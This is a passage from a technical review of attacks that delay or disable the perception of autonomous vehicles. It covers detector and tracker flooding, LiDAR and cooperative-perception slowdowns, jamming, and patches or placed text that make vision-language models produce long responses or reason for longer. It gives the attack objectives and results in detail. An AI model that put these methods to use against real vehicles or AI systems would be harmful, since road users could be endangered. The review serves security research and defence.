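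Each altered image took about 6.7 seconds to generate on a powerful graphics card. A car moving at 60 kilometres per hour travels more than 110 metres in that time, so the attacker would have to prepare the image before knowing exactly what the camera will see. Zeng and colleagues suggest altering a few frames at critical moments or printing the changes as patches. So far, they have tested the attack only on digital images.

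## Latency attacks on camera perception

A latency attack on a camera system slows perception with a crafted image whose content makes one stage of the software do far more work. The image has the same number of pixels as any other frame, and the attacker does not need to send extra frames.

### Where an image can add work

Most of a detector's computation does not depend on the image's content, because the image size and the number of candidate positions are fixed. Researchers had already slowed language models with inputs called sponge examples. *Can't Slow me Down* (2024) explains that these inputs activate more of a network's neurons and so add multiplications. In *Phantom Sponges*, Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2022) tried the same approach on a YOLO detector and failed, because most of its neurons are already active for ordinary images, which leaves little computation to add.

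The later stages are different, because the work done by NMS and the tracker depends on how many boxes they receive. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Overload*, analysed NMS on a graphics processor. If *n* boxes pass the confidence threshold, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs to compare, so 80 boxes make 3,160 pairs and 19,200 boxes make about 184 million. For large numbers of boxes, the team found that the running time followed

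$$T = s\,(n^2 + bn)$$

where *b* is the number of boxes that survive and *s* is a constant that depends mainly on the hardware. If NMS deletes nearly every box, *T* is about *sn*². If every box survives, *b* equals *n* and *T* is 2*sn*². An attacker who stops NMS from deleting boxes can therefore at most double its running time, while one who doubles the number of boxes quadruples it.

When there are few boxes, fixed overheads take up most of the time and the formula does not apply. This helps explain why the problem went unnoticed, since developers usually test detectors with ordinary images on fast hardware.

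In the worst case, NMS keeps one box in each pass and deletes none of the others. The comparisons in successive passes then add up to the number of pairs of boxes, so the running time is quadratic, as Chen and colleagues found. Shapira and colleagues describe the worst case as factorial, but that would mean multiplying 19,200 by 19,199 by 19,198 and so on, which is more work than any computer could finish.

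A tracker also makes comparisons in pairs, between stored tracks and new detections. With 20 tracks and 10 detections, it calculates 200 similarities and then looks for the best set of matches. Gu and colleagues note in their survey that matching time can grow with the cube of the number of tracks or detections, whichever is larger. A false detection therefore adds processing time in the current frame, and in later frames too if it creates a track.

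### Daedalus and Phantom Sponges

The first attack on NMS was meant to produce wrong output. *Daedalus* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2019) shrank the detector's boxes until they overlapped too little for NMS to delete them. In the earlier example, two 100-pixel boxes with centers 20 pixels apart had an IoU of about 0.67. If both shrink to 20 pixels, they only touch and their IoU is zero.

Daedalus filled the detectors' output with small false boxes, raising the share of false detections to 99.9% and cutting mean average precision to zero. Wang and colleagues designed some of their images against several popular detectors at once, so the attack could work without knowing the target's parameters. They also demonstrated it with printed posters. Daedalus is an integrity attack, but it showed that an attacker could control how many boxes pass through NMS.

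Phantom Sponges uses the same weakness to cost time. It adds a universal perturbation, which is a single pattern that the attacker computes in advance and applies to every frame. Shapira and colleagues trained the pattern by minimising

$$\lambda_1 L_{\text{objects}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{area}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{IoU}}$$

averaged over the training images. The weights λ set how much each loss matters:

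- *L*<sub>objects</sub> falls as more candidates approach the confidence threshold, which sends more boxes to NMS.
- *L*<sub>area</sub> falls as the boxes shrink, so that NMS deletes fewer of them.
- *L*<sub>IoU</sub> falls when the detector still reports the real objects in their original positions, which makes the attack harder to notice.

Preserving the real objects conflicts with adding as many false ones as possible. The team measured this trade-off with YOLOv5 on driving images.

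| Pattern | Boxes entering NMS | NMS time | Original objects still detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 2.2 ms | 100% |
| Balanced | 9,000 | 13 ms | 77% |
| Maximum slowdown | 19,200 | 37.1 ms | 18% |

The balanced pattern puts most of its phantom boxes near the sides of the image and leaves the centre, where vehicles usually appear, largely unchanged. It increased total processing time by 45%. A separate test on 15 driving videos used the maximum-slowdown pattern, which raised the average time per frame from 24.7 to 62.2 milliseconds and slowed the detector from about 40 frames per second to 16. The 77% detection rate does not apply to that pattern. A driver-assistance system under that attack would be slow and would also miss most of what was on the road.

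Even the balanced pattern leaves phantom boxes in the final list, so both versions violate the detector's integrity. They also violate its availability if they make it miss its deadline. For example, 62 milliseconds per frame would be too slow for a limit of 33 milliseconds.

Later attacks have the same trade-off. The survey by Gu and colleagues describes Groundswell, which looks for regions where phantom boxes interfere less with real ones. Its most aggressive setting raised processing time from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds and preserved 18% of the original detections. A more cautious setting preserved 64% but raised processing time to only 24.0 milliseconds.

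The attacker also has to know which detector the car uses. When Shapira and colleagues applied a pattern made for YOLOv5 to YOLOv3 and YOLOv4, no more than about 10 boxes reached NMS, and NMS ran at normal speed. YOLOv3 found only 10% of the original objects, and YOLOv4 found only 5%. An attacker who guessed the wrong model would therefore have hidden most road users instead of delaying their detection. A pattern trained on all three models slowed all three.

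### Overload

Chen and colleagues argued that Phantom Sponges put effort into the wrong goals. Shrinking boxes and preventing overlaps can at most double the running time, and calculating the overlap of every pair makes the attack expensive to prepare. In their measurements of NMS, adding boxes raised the running time by up to 20 times, whereas preventing their deletion raised it only about twofold. Overload therefore maximises a single quantity:

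$$\max_x \sum_i F(c_i)$$

Here *c*<sub>i</sub> is the confidence of candidate *i* in the altered image *x*, and the function *F* increases with confidence. The attack also divides the image into a grid and concentrates its changes on cells that contain few boxes, because crowded cells have little room for more. Chen and colleagues call this spatial attention.

They tested the attack on 1,000 general photographs using a Jetson NX, a small computer for running neural networks inside devices. Two versions of YOLOv5 normally took 16.4 and 11.5 milliseconds per image, and the attack increased these times to about 213 and 127 milliseconds, or 13.0 and 11.0 times as long. The detectors could output at most 25,200 candidates, and the attack created over 20,000 phantoms for the slower detector in more than 90% of the images.

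In Phantom Sponges, a similar flood took only 37 milliseconds of NMS time on a different graphics processor. The studies also differed in software, so hardware may not explain the whole gap, but a slowdown measured on one computer is clearly a poor guide to the slowdown on another. The survey by Gu and colleagues discusses a later re-evaluation that cast doubt on whether attacks on NMS would have much effect in practice.

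Chen and colleagues define total time as the time spent processing an image plus the time it spends waiting for the processor. At 30 frames per second, a detector that needs 213 milliseconds per frame finishes fewer than five frames in the first second while 30 arrive. If the software processes every frame in order, it is 25 frames behind by the end of that second. If it discards old frames, the delay stops growing, but the car gets detections from fewer than five frames per second.

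Overload needs full knowledge of the detector and must calculate a new perturbation for each image. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this seems impractical outside the laboratory and present the attack as a way to find weaknesses before deployment.

### SlowTrack and the tracker's memory

When an attack produces 20,000 boxes, the tracker usually does not receive them all, because the software caps the number of detections it passes on. According to the survey by Gu and colleagues, the software that Ultralytics publishes for YOLO detectors keeps at most 300 by default. It applies this cap after NMS, so the cap limits the tracker's work but not the work of NMS.

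*SlowTrack* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023), presented at AAAI in 2024, tries to get around the cap by exploiting the tracker's memory. When the detector stops finding an object, the tracker keeps the lost track for *R* frames and compares it with every new detection.

An attacker can fill this memory by creating different phantom objects in successive frames. Let *D* be the largest number of detections allowed in one frame (not the deadline, which had the same symbol earlier). If each frame's phantoms create new tracks and the tracker keeps them all for *R* frames, it stores up to *R* × *D* tracks. It then compares each of them with up to *D* new detections:

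$$(R \times D) \times D = R \cdot D^2$$

Ma and colleagues write this bound as O(*R*·*D*²), meaning that the work grows at most in proportion to *R*·*D*².

Suppose the cap is 300 detections per frame and the tracker keeps lost tracks for 30 frames. If it stored only one frame's worth of tracks, it would compare 300 tracks with 300 detections, or 90,000 pairings. With a full memory, it compares 9,000 tracks with 300 detections, or 2.7 million pairings, which is 30 times as many. The work of finding the best matches among those pairings can grow by an even larger factor.

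### The two stages and three losses

The phantoms have to appear in a particular order to fill the memory. If they stayed in one place, the tracker would match them to existing tracks instead of creating new ones. SlowTrack therefore divides the image into regions and moves the phantoms from one to another.

In the initialisation stage, phantom boxes appear in one region for as many consecutive frames as the tracker needs to accept a new object. They then disappear from that region and appear in the next. The new boxes are too far from the stored tracks to match them, so the tracker creates new tracks. In the maintenance stage, the phantoms return briefly to each region before its tracks expire. The tracker matches them to the lost tracks and restarts their *R*-frame countdown.

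For example, a tracker might accept objects after one frame and keep lost tracks for three. The phantoms appear at the top of the image in frame 1, in the middle in frame 2 and at the bottom in frame 3. In frame 4 they return to the top, before the tracker has deleted the tracks there. As the cycle repeats, the tracker stores three times as many tracks as there are phantoms in any one frame.

A scheduling algorithm chooses the region for each frame. It starts a new region when there is time and returns to an old one when its tracks are about to expire. If the tracker needs *H* frames to accept an object, the algorithm can maintain at most *R* − *H* + 1 regions. A tracker that accepts objects more slowly therefore slightly reduces the number of regions the attacker can maintain.

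Having chosen a region, the attack optimises the image with three losses. *C* is the set of candidate boxes in that region.

$$L_{\text{score}} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i \in C} \max(\tau - c_i,\, \lambda)$$

$$L_{\text{area}} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i \in C} \left(\frac{w_i h_i}{WH}\right)^2$$

$$L_{\text{match}} = \Psi(\text{stored tracks},\, \text{selected boxes})$$

The score loss pushes each box's confidence *c*<sub>i</sub> above the threshold τ, and λ sets the point beyond which a higher score brings no benefit. The area loss shrinks each box (width *w*<sub>i</sub>, height *h*<sub>i</sub>) relative to the image (width *W*, height *H*). As in Daedalus, this keeps NMS from deleting the phantoms. The matching loss applies when the phantoms return to a region. Ψ measures how much they differ from the stored tracks by the tracker's criteria, such as position, and the attacker makes that difference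 small enough for the tracker to match them. Another term penalises large changes to the image.

Ma and colleagues tested the losses by removing one at a time. Without the score loss, the slowdown disappeared because too few phantoms passed the confidence threshold. With all three losses, perception time increased by 50.9 times its normal value, compared with 34.0 times without the area loss and 38.3 times without the matching loss. The attacker needs full knowledge of the detector but not the tracker's exact parameters.

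### Measured delays and simulated crashes

Ma and colleagues compared the attacks across four perception systems, three graphics processors and two video collections. One system combined YOLOv5 with SORT, a simple tracker similar to those in industrial driving software. They ran it on an RTX 2080 Ti graphics processor with video from MOT17, a standard tracking benchmark. The distances in the table are how far a car travels at 50 kilometres per hour during each delay, and the normal latency is calculated from the paper's ratios.

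| Attack | Perception latency | Distance travelled | Crash rate, lane change | Crash rate, junction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | About 20 ms | 0.3 m | 0% | 0% |
| Phantom Sponges | 199 ms | 2.8 m | 10% | 20% |
| Overload | 411 ms | 5.7 m | 30% | 40% |
| SlowTrack | 1,082 ms | 15.0 m | 100% | 90% |

On the two other graphics processors, SlowTrack's latency was similar, at 847 and 1,018 milliseconds, but the increase relative to normal was only 18.5 and 25.7 times because those processors were slower without an attack. The delay in milliseconds is therefore a better guide to danger than the multiple, which can be large simply because the system is usually fast.

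The crash rates come from Apollo running in a driving simulator. In one scenario, another vehicle changed lanes near Apollo's car, and in the other, the cars met at a junction with a stop sign. The team ran each condition ten times. Averaged over both scenarios and all four perception systems, SlowTrack caused crashes in 95% of runs, compared with 41% for Overload and 20% for Phantom Sponges. These averages are from the paper's table, which contradicts the 70% given for SlowTrack in the introduction.

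The team measured the delay separately, modelled it and added it to Apollo's perception instead of feeding Apollo the altered images. This isolates the effect of late information but leaves out the phantom objects that the real attack would create. Those objects might make the car brake, which could prevent some of the simulated crashes.

Crash rates also did not consistently rise with average delay. With the tracker ByteTrack, SlowTrack produced a latency of 621 milliseconds and caused crashes in 80% and 90% of runs in the two scenarios. With BoT-SORT, Phantom Sponges produced a latency of 2,460 milliseconds but caused crashes in only 40% and 50% of runs. Variation in the delay over time might explain this. The paper also states that the simulated delays were modelled on SORT's results, yet it lists separate crash rates for all four systems, so it is unclear what delay each run used. The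 results support the claim that delays of around a second can cause crashes, but they do not show how much each extra 100 milliseconds adds to the risk.

The survey by Gu and colleagues includes a later measurement of SlowTrack on a Jetson AGX Orin, an embedded computer, using ByteTrack and a different YOLO detector. The average number of stored tracks rose from 20.5 to 1,677.7, and tracking time rose from 3.27 to 139.90 milliseconds. The attack worked on this hardware too, though the delay was much shorter than a second. It also reduced a standard tracking score from 57.19 to 1.08 out of 100. SlowTrack violates the tracker's integrity as well as its availability, because it fills the output with objects that do not exist.

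All these tests changed recorded video digitally. In a preliminary test, Ma and colleagues confined the changes to a patch. This increased latency by 82.3 times the normal value, compared with 50.9 times for a faint change to the whole image. They suggest that the patch did better because its changes could be much stronger. They did not print the patch, and they left open whether SlowTrack would work on a road.

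### Projecting a latency attack

An attacker on a road cannot alter the sky or every building in view. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *SlowPerception* that this makes earlier latency attacks much weaker in the physical world. SlowTrack is especially affected because it divides the available surface into regions. If a wall has room for 200 phantom boxes and the attacker needs ten regions, each region has room for only 20. The tracker's memory then contains about 200 tracks, no more than if all the phantoms had appeared at once.

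SlowPerception uses the whole surface in every frame and changes the shape of the phantoms instead of their position. A projector plays a repeating sequence of patterns. One pattern might make the detector report wide boxes, and the next tall boxes in the same place. Suppose one phantom is 30 pixels wide and 10 tall, and the next is 10 wide and 30 tall with the same centre. They share 100 square pixels and together cover 500, so their IoU is 0.2. A tracker that requires an IoU of at least 0.3 treats them as different objects and creates a new track for the second.

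The attack keeps the score and area losses from SlowTrack and adds a loss for the ratio of width to height:

$$L_{\text{ratio}} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i \in C}\left(\frac{w_i}{h_i} - r\right)^2$$

The attacker picks a different target ratio *r* for each pattern. Ma and colleagues also used expectation over transformation to make the patterns robust to changes in colour, shape and position. The projector did not need to be synchronised with the camera, because repeating the sequence was enough.

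The team tested the patterns in two car parks, where they recorded video from the viewpoint of a moving vehicle making a U-turn or a left turn. They processed the video with YOLOv5 and three trackers on three computers. They also adapted Phantom Sponges and SlowTrack for projection to compare them with the attack. The table gives average latencies calculated from the paper's results.

| Tracker | Phantom Sponges | SlowTrack | SlowPerception |
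|---|---|---|---|
| SORT | 0.08 s | 0.10 s | 1.48 s |
| OC-SORT | 0.10 s | 0.19 s | 0.94 s |
| BoostTrack+ | 0.58 s | 0.55 s | 4.69 s |

Ma and colleagues report an average delay of 2.5 seconds for SlowPerception, although the individual results average 2.4. Those results ranged from 0.8 to 5.7 seconds, and tracking accounted for about 99% of the delay. BoostTrack+ was the slowest tracker because it also analyses the appearance of every detection, which makes it more accurate in normal driving but means each phantom takes longer to process.

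The comparison shows that latency attacks can be much weaker in physical tests than in digital ones. With SORT, latency under SlowTrack was more than a second in its original evaluation, but about a tenth of a second when the attack was projected. SlowPerception was also weaker in the physical test than on digitally altered video, where latency averaged 8.3 seconds. Part of SlowPerception's advantage over the older attacks may come from testing them under conditions they were not designed for.

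SlowPerception also puts fewer phantoms in the tracker's final output. In a digital test with SORT, the output averaged 3.9 objects per frame, compared with 13.2 with SlowTrack's schedule. The other phantoms stayed in the tracker's memory as lost tracks, which added processing time without reaching the planner. Ma and colleagues consider this more dangerous because a planner that receives many phantoms may stop the car before a collision.

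The researchers also tested SlowPerception's effect on driving in simulators, again by adding a measured delay to perception. They used the average delay for OC-SORT, the tracker that SlowPerception slowed least. At speeds of 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour, the car failed to avoid a vehicle changing lanes, or drove through a stop sign, in 97% of runs on average. At 35 miles per hour, a car travels nearly 15 metres during a 0.94-second delay. The much shorter delays from the two older attacks had no effect except in one condition, where SlowTrack caused stop-sign violations in 20% of runs.

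The attack still requires knowledge of the detector. A sequence designed for YOLOv5 did not noticeably slow systems that used YOLOv3 or YOLOv4. Sequences designed on several detectors slowed systems that used any of those detectors, with latencies of 3.1 to 8.7 seconds in a digital test, but a sequence designed on YOLOv5 and YOLOv4 had almost no effect on YOLOv3. The attack failed whenever the target detector was not among those used to design it, although the paper presents these results as evidence of black-box transfer between detectors. The evidence for transfer between trackers is much stronger, since the same sequence slowed all three.

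*Investigating Physical Latency Attacks Against Camera-Based Perception* (2025) introduced DetStorm, another projector attack, built by different researchers. According to the survey by Gu and colleagues, DetStorm increased the number of detected objects by an average of 506% and caused delays of up to 8.1 seconds. That maximum can't be compared directly with SlowPerception's average delay of 2.5 seconds. Together, the two projects make physical latency attacks more credible than the digital tests alone did, although SlowPerception's road footage was recorded in car parks and its crashes occurred in simulators.

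### Detectors without NMS

Phantom Sponges and Overload slow down NMS, a stage that detectors such as YOLOv10 and YOLO26 do not use. RT-DETR also avoids NMS and outputs a fixed set of 300 predictions. *TrackFlood* (Gu et al., September 2026) tested whether an attacker could still delay a system built on these detectors.

Under attack, the detectors took 0.99 to 1.01 times as long as usual, but the false detections still reached the tracker and gave it more work.

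TrackFlood maximises the smoothed count of detections. It also maximises a measure of how widely the detections spread across the image, because phantoms close together may merge into a single track. For example, four phantoms at horizontal positions 48, 50, 51 and 52 could become one track, whereas four at 10, 40, 60 and 90 would probably create four tracks.

For each detector, the team trained a universal pattern on recorded driving video and applied it to frames not used in training. They ran the software on a Jetson AGX Orin with a limit of 33 milliseconds per frame. The table shows the combined time of the detector and ByteTrack relative to normal, and the share of frames that exceeded the limit.

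| Detector | Slowdown at 8/255 | Missed at 8/255 | Slowdown at 32/255 | Missed at 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10 | 1.47 times | 0% | 6.90 times | 62% |
| YOLO26 | 1.18 times | 0% | 3.10 times | 0% |
| RT-DETR | 1.09 times | 0% | 1.90 times | 26% |

At 8/255, the effect was small. With YOLOv10, 99% of frames still took about 10 milliseconds or less. If the safe deadline is 33 milliseconds, this attack violates the detector's integrity but not the tracker's availability, even though it is meant to cause delay.

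ByteTrack was severely overloaded only at 32/255, which allows pixel changes four times as large as 8/255 does. OC-SORT, which spends more time on matching, was easier to overload. With YOLO26 at 16/255, it missed 69% of deadlines. With YOLOv10 at 32/255, it took 13.54 times as long as normal and missed every deadline. The choice of tracker can therefore matter as much as the choice of detector.

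A missed deadline does not always mean the attack succeeded. BoT-SORT can compensate for the camera's movement by analysing the whole image, which takes roughly 12 to 21 milliseconds regardless of the number of objects. With this step switched on, BoT-SORT missed between 6% and 70% of deadlines at 4/255, although the attack slowed it by only about 1%. Most of those misses probably came from the system's normal workload, which left too little spare time.

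A limit on predictions is not enough protection on its own. RT-DETR's limit of 300 makes it hard to flood when the road is quiet, but in crowded scenes it reports more objects than the small YOLO detectors do, and the attack adds to that larger number. In a separate test at 8/255, its detections rose from 22.8 to 65.4 per frame and ByteTrack took 2.22 times as long. Total time was only 1.22 times as long, because RT-DETR itself takes up most of it.

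These total times assume that the detector and tracker run one after the other. Many systems run them at the same time on successive frames, so a slower tracker does not reduce the frame rate until it takes longer than the detector. Beyond that point, any further increase in tracking time reduces the frame rate. The slowdowns in the table could therefore be too high or too low for such a system.

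The results also depend on other features of the test. Many of the phantoms belonged to irrelevant classes such as chairs and umbrellas, which a driving system could discard before tracking. The attacker had to know the detector's parameters and alter the digital image between the camera and the detector. However, Gu and colleagues did not try SlowTrack's method of returning to lost tracks before they expire. Combining it with their attack might fill the tracker's memory more effectively, so the small slowdowns at 8/255 do not prove that systems without NMS are safe from faint changes.

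## Other ways to make perception late or absent

Latency attacks also work on LiDAR detectors, perception shared between vehicles, and language models that interpret video. An attacker can stop a car without adding computation, by overwhelming a sensor or exploiting a conservative planner.

### LiDAR detectors

*SlowLiDAR* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) looks for the stage of a LiDAR detector that an attacker could slow down most. The software first sorts the points into cells. This takes time proportional to the number of points, so an attacker would have to add a great many to cause a delay. The neural network that follows does a fixed amount of work. The stage an attacker can slow down most is therefore NMS, as in camera detectors.

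In some detectors, the sorting stage makes the attack harder to design. A cell counts as either occupied or empty, so moving a point slightly has no effect until it crosses into the next cell, and the gradient is zero. Liu and colleagues replaced this yes-or-no step with a steep but smooth curve while they optimised the attack. Their loss has one term that raises the confidence of as many boxes as possible and another that keeps the boxes small and far apart, so that NMS deletes few of them. Leaving out a lower limit, the second term is

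$$L_{\text{spread}} = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i \neq j}\frac{\sqrt{S_i S_j}}{D_{ij}}$$

where *N* is the number of boxes, *S* is a box's area and *D* is the distance between two boxes' centres. Two boxes of 4 square metres contribute 2 to the sum if they are 2 metres apart, but only 0.5 if they are 8 metres apart.

The team tested two versions of the attack on KITTI, a dataset of recorded drives. One moved existing points slightly and the other added up to 3% more points. The table gives total processing time on an RTX 3090 Ti graphics processor as a multiple of the normal time.

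| Detector | NMS software | Moving points | Adding points |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO3D | Python | 328 | 96 |
| Complex-YOLO | Python | 138 | 37 |
| PIXOR | Python | 86 | 49 |
| SECOND | Python with GPU acceleration | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| PointPillars | C++ | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| VoxelNet | C++ | 3.9 | 2.9 |

The largest slowdowns all come from detectors that ran NMS in ordinary Python, which is much slower than C++ for this kind of work. A manufacturer would be unlikely to use Python for this in a car. PointPillars, which the driving system Autoware uses, took about four times as long as normal. With that slowdown, a detector that normally takes 20 milliseconds would still finish within the 100 milliseconds between LiDAR scans, but one that normally takes 30 would not.

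The attacker in this study knows the detector's internals and edits the LiDAR data digitally. When the team allowed changes only in directions where a LiDAR fires its laser, the attack on PointPillars still multiplied the number of boxes by about 91, compared with 167 without the restriction. They did not try to produce the points with a laser. Sato and colleagues could inject chosen patterns into only one of nine sensors, an old model, so the version that adds points would be hard to carry out on a newer LiDAR. Point clouds designed for one detector also had little effect on the others.

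Liu and colleagues had limited success against detectors such as PointRCNN, which work directly on the points. These detectors generate thousands of candidates for every scan and cap their number fairly low, so their workload is already close to its maximum.

### Cooperative perception

*CP-FREEZER* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to cooperative perception, in which vehicles exchange feature maps. The attacker controls one participating vehicle, knows the victim's software and alters the feature map their vehicle sends. The victim combines this map with its own and runs NMS on the resulting boxes.

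Wang and colleagues also considered slowing the stage that combines the maps. Its running time grows with the square of the number of vehicles, so an attacker would need to control many vehicles to slow it much, whereas one is enough to flood NMS with boxes. The attack raises the confidence of as many boxes as it can. It also penalises boxes that are too large or at an implausible height, because simple checks might remove them.

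As in Zhang and colleagues' attacks on shared data, the attacker has to act before the victim's latest data arrives. Wang and colleagues therefore took the victim's previous feature map and shifted it to allow for the car's movement. With this step, the attack raised the latency of the algorithm Where2comm to about 49 times normal, compared with 1.7 times without it.

The paper reports a slowdown of more than 90 times and a 100% success rate on a "real-world vehicle testbed". The testbed was a vehicle's on-board computer processing OPV2V, a dataset recorded in the CARLA simulator, and no car drove during the test. The attack counted as successful on a frame if processing took longer than 1.5 seconds.

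| Algorithm | Normal latency, on-board computer | Latency under attack | Frames over 1.5 s | Latency under attack, RTX 4090 | Frames over 1.5 s, RTX 4090 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoAlign | 0.05 s | 4.08 s | 100% | 1.73 s | 99.8% |
| AttFusion | 0.04 s | 2.98 s | 99.6% | 1.29 s | 1.1% |
| Where2comm | 0.05 s | 2.25 s | 96.9% | 1.04 s | 0.6% |
| V2VAM | 0.04 s | 1.01 s | 15.3% | 0.48 s | 0% |

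Both headline figures come from CoAlign. The attack badly affected three of the four algorithms on the on-board computer, but only CoAlign regularly exceeded 1.5 seconds on the faster RTX 4090. That threshold is lenient. The attack's success rate against V2VAM on the RTX 4090 was 0%, but the average delay was almost half a second, long enough for the LiDAR to complete nearly five more scans.

Integrity and availability attacks overlap here too. Wang and colleagues also tried projected gradient descent with the usual aim of making the detections wrong. As a side effect, it created so many false boxes that CoAlign took more than 1.5 seconds on 51% of frames on the on-board computer. CP-FREEZER, which is designed to cause delay, also reduced the average precision of all four algorithms to zero.

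The paper says the attacker can prepare the altered data in real time, at 50 milliseconds per iteration. The evaluation used ten optimisation steps per frame. If an iteration means one step, preparing each frame would take half a second, too slow to keep up with the LiDAR.

### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and responds in text. It generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and stops when it generates a marker that ends the response. Each token requires another pass through the model, so an attacker can delay the response by making it longer. This doesn't require changing the size of the images and doesn't involve NMS.

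*VIDDoS* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) attacks models that answer questions about video. In its driving example, the system asks whether a human needs to take over, and the model would normally reply with a single word. The attacker knows the model's parameters and trains one patch that works on many videos. Software inserts the patch at the same place in every frame, usually a corner, where it is less likely to cover traffic.

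The patch's loss has three parts. The first rewards the model for starting a long, repetitive text chosen by the attacker. The second penalises "Yes", "No" or the end marker as the first token. The third discourages the model from stopping during the first *K* tokens:

$$L_{\text{stop}} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\big(1 - p_k(\text{end})\big)$$

Here *p*<sub>k</sub>(end) is the probability that the model ends its response at step *k*. A probability of 90% adds about 2.3 to the sum, while 10% adds about 0.1.

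The following results are for BDD-X, a collection of driving videos. The team limited every response to 512 tokens.

| Model | Tokens, normal | Tokens, attacked | Latency, normal | Latency, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 2 | 395 | 0.16 s | 15.57 s |
| Video-LLaVA-7B | 2 | 411 | 0.38 s | 11.47 s |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 28 | 334 | 1.12 s | 9.38 s |

Video-LLaVA's response became more than 205 times as long, as the abstract states. The abstract also gives a latency increase of "more than 15×", but this seems to be a number of seconds mistaken for a multiple. Qwen3-VL's latency rose by 15.4 seconds, to about 97 times its normal value. LLaVA-NeXT-Video's latency rose to only about eight times normal, partly because its usual responses are longer.

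The exact multiples are uncertain because the paper gives different token counts for Qwen3-VL on BDD-X. It reports an average of 395 in its main results, but 173 for the default settings in a test of design choices, and 487 in a test of random sampling with the randomness switched off. The evidence that the patch must be visible is clearer, since the model gave its normal two-token response when the team added faint noise instead of replacing the pixels.

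No model controlled a vehicle in these tests. Besides recorded video, Tang and colleagues used a simulated stream in which the model repeatedly advised on whether a driver should take over. Each request had to wait for the previous one to finish, so delays could build up:

$$\tau_t = r_t + \max(0,\; \tau_{t-1} - \Delta t)$$

τ<sub>t</sub> is the delay for request *t*, *r*<sub>t</sub> is the time the model needs to process it, and Δ*t* is the time between requests, all in seconds. If each response takes 5 seconds and requests arrive every 2 seconds, the first three delays are 5, 8 and 11 seconds. Tang and colleagues assume that a driver needs 2.72 seconds to regain control. With 10 seconds until a hazard, the first warning would arrive in time but the second would not. A system that discarded old requests would avoid this build-up of delay, though each response would still be slow.

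*Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) places text in a robot's surroundings to make its model reason for longer. The text has to seem to require careful reasoning, so arbitrary text does not work reliably. *ReasonBreak* (2026) studies driving models that write out their reasoning and finds that latency rises linearly with the number of reasoning tokens, but that disrupting the reasoning often has little effect on the planned path. A slowdown attack on such a model could still be dangerous if the path has to wait for the reasoning to finish.

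*ChronoPatch* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does not assume that the attacker knows the model. The attacker sees only the finished responses and repeatedly changes a small part of the image to make them longer. On ordinary photographs, this increased the latency of four open models by 48% to 293%. With up to 500 queries for each of three commercial services, it raised latency to between 1.82 and 2.29 times normal. These effects are much smaller than those in the white-box driving tests. The attacker also has to optimise each image separately, which would be difficult with a moving camera.

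In *DrivingBench* (2026), several vision-language models drove a real Toyota Corolla that could keep moving while a model generated its next command. The median time between a model's previous action and its next motion command ranged from 4.9 to 22.2 seconds. With Astra, the fastest model, the car typically travelled about 4 metres between capturing an image and accepting the resulting command. If an attack doubled that delay at the same speed, the car would travel about 8 metres before accepting the command. This is only an extrapolation, since *DrivingBench* did not include an attacker and the attacks were not tested on a vehicle.

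### Blinding and jamming sensors

An attacker can also prevent a sensor from capturing the measurements that perception needs. A camera pixel has a maximum value, usually 255. Suppose a dark car registers as 60 and the road behind it as 140. If a light adds 50 to both, they become 110 and 190, and the car still stands out. If it adds 200, both reach 255 and the car disappears. No software can recover the difference from that image, however well it was trained.

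LiDAR jamming floods the receiver with light so that it cannot pick out the real echoes. Radar jamming does the same with radio waves, and the jammer has an advantage over distance. A radar signal spreads out on the way to an object and again on the way back, so the power of the echo falls with the fourth power of the distance *R*. The jammer's signal makes only one trip and falls with the square:

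$$P_{\text{echo}} \propto \frac{1}{R^4}, \qquad P_{\text{jam}} \propto \frac{1}{R^2}$$

If the jammer is on the object it is meant to hide, doubling the distance makes the echo 16 times weaker but the jamming signal only 4 times weaker. Jamming therefore works best at long range, and the object may reappear as the car approaches.

This research is older than most work on adversarial examples in driving. *Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors*, by Petit and colleagues, reported experiments on a camera and a LiDAR in 2015. Yan and colleagues included radar in their 2016 work on sensor attacks. A more recent form of LiDAR jamming is high-frequency removal, which Sato and colleagues tested on a vehicle at 60 kilometres per hour.

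Reviews of attacks on AI often leave out blinding and jamming because neither depends on a weakness in a model. The attacker needs no gradients, loss function or adversarial example, and the attack would work just as well against software with no neural network. Gu and colleagues' survey defines latency attacks as availability attacks "whose specific lever is computational cost", which excludes blinding a camera because it gives the detector no extra work. Gupta and Passerone organise their review around eight kinds of attack, including data poisoning, model extraction and evasion, but not jamming, although the review covers vision systems that include LiDAR and radar.

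Even a review that includes these attacks may not count them as availability attacks, because blinding a camera violates the detector's availability only if the software withholds its output. A low count of availability attacks on AI is therefore weak evidence of how easily someone could disable a car's sensors.

An attacker can also jam the radio link between cooperating vehicles. Wang and colleagues did not pursue this because the victim would go back to its own sensors. It would lose the other vehicles' view of hidden areas, but its own perception would still finish on time. Their latency attack does more damage because the victim accepts the message and then spends seconds processing it.

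### Stopping the car through its planner

A car can also stop when its perception is correct and on time. Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Too Afraid to Drive*, looked for harmless objects that make a planner give up a reasonable manoeuvre. The attacker they assume can leave cardboard boxes or parked bicycles beside the road, walk on the pavement or drive a normal car, but cannot interfere with the victim's software or sensors. They do not count blocking the road as an attack, because a planner should stop for a real obstruction.

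One type of flaw comes from the safety margin that planners leave around stationary objects. Suppose there are objects on both sides of the lane, *g* metres apart. If the planner requires a margin *b* on each side of a car of width *w*, it treats the lane as blocked when

$$g - 2b < w$$

For example, suppose a lane is 3 metres wide and a box sits 0.4 metres outside each edge, so the boxes are 3.8 metres apart. A car 2 metres wide could drive between them with 0.9 metres to spare on each side, but a planner that requires 1 metre would stop, even though the lane is clear.

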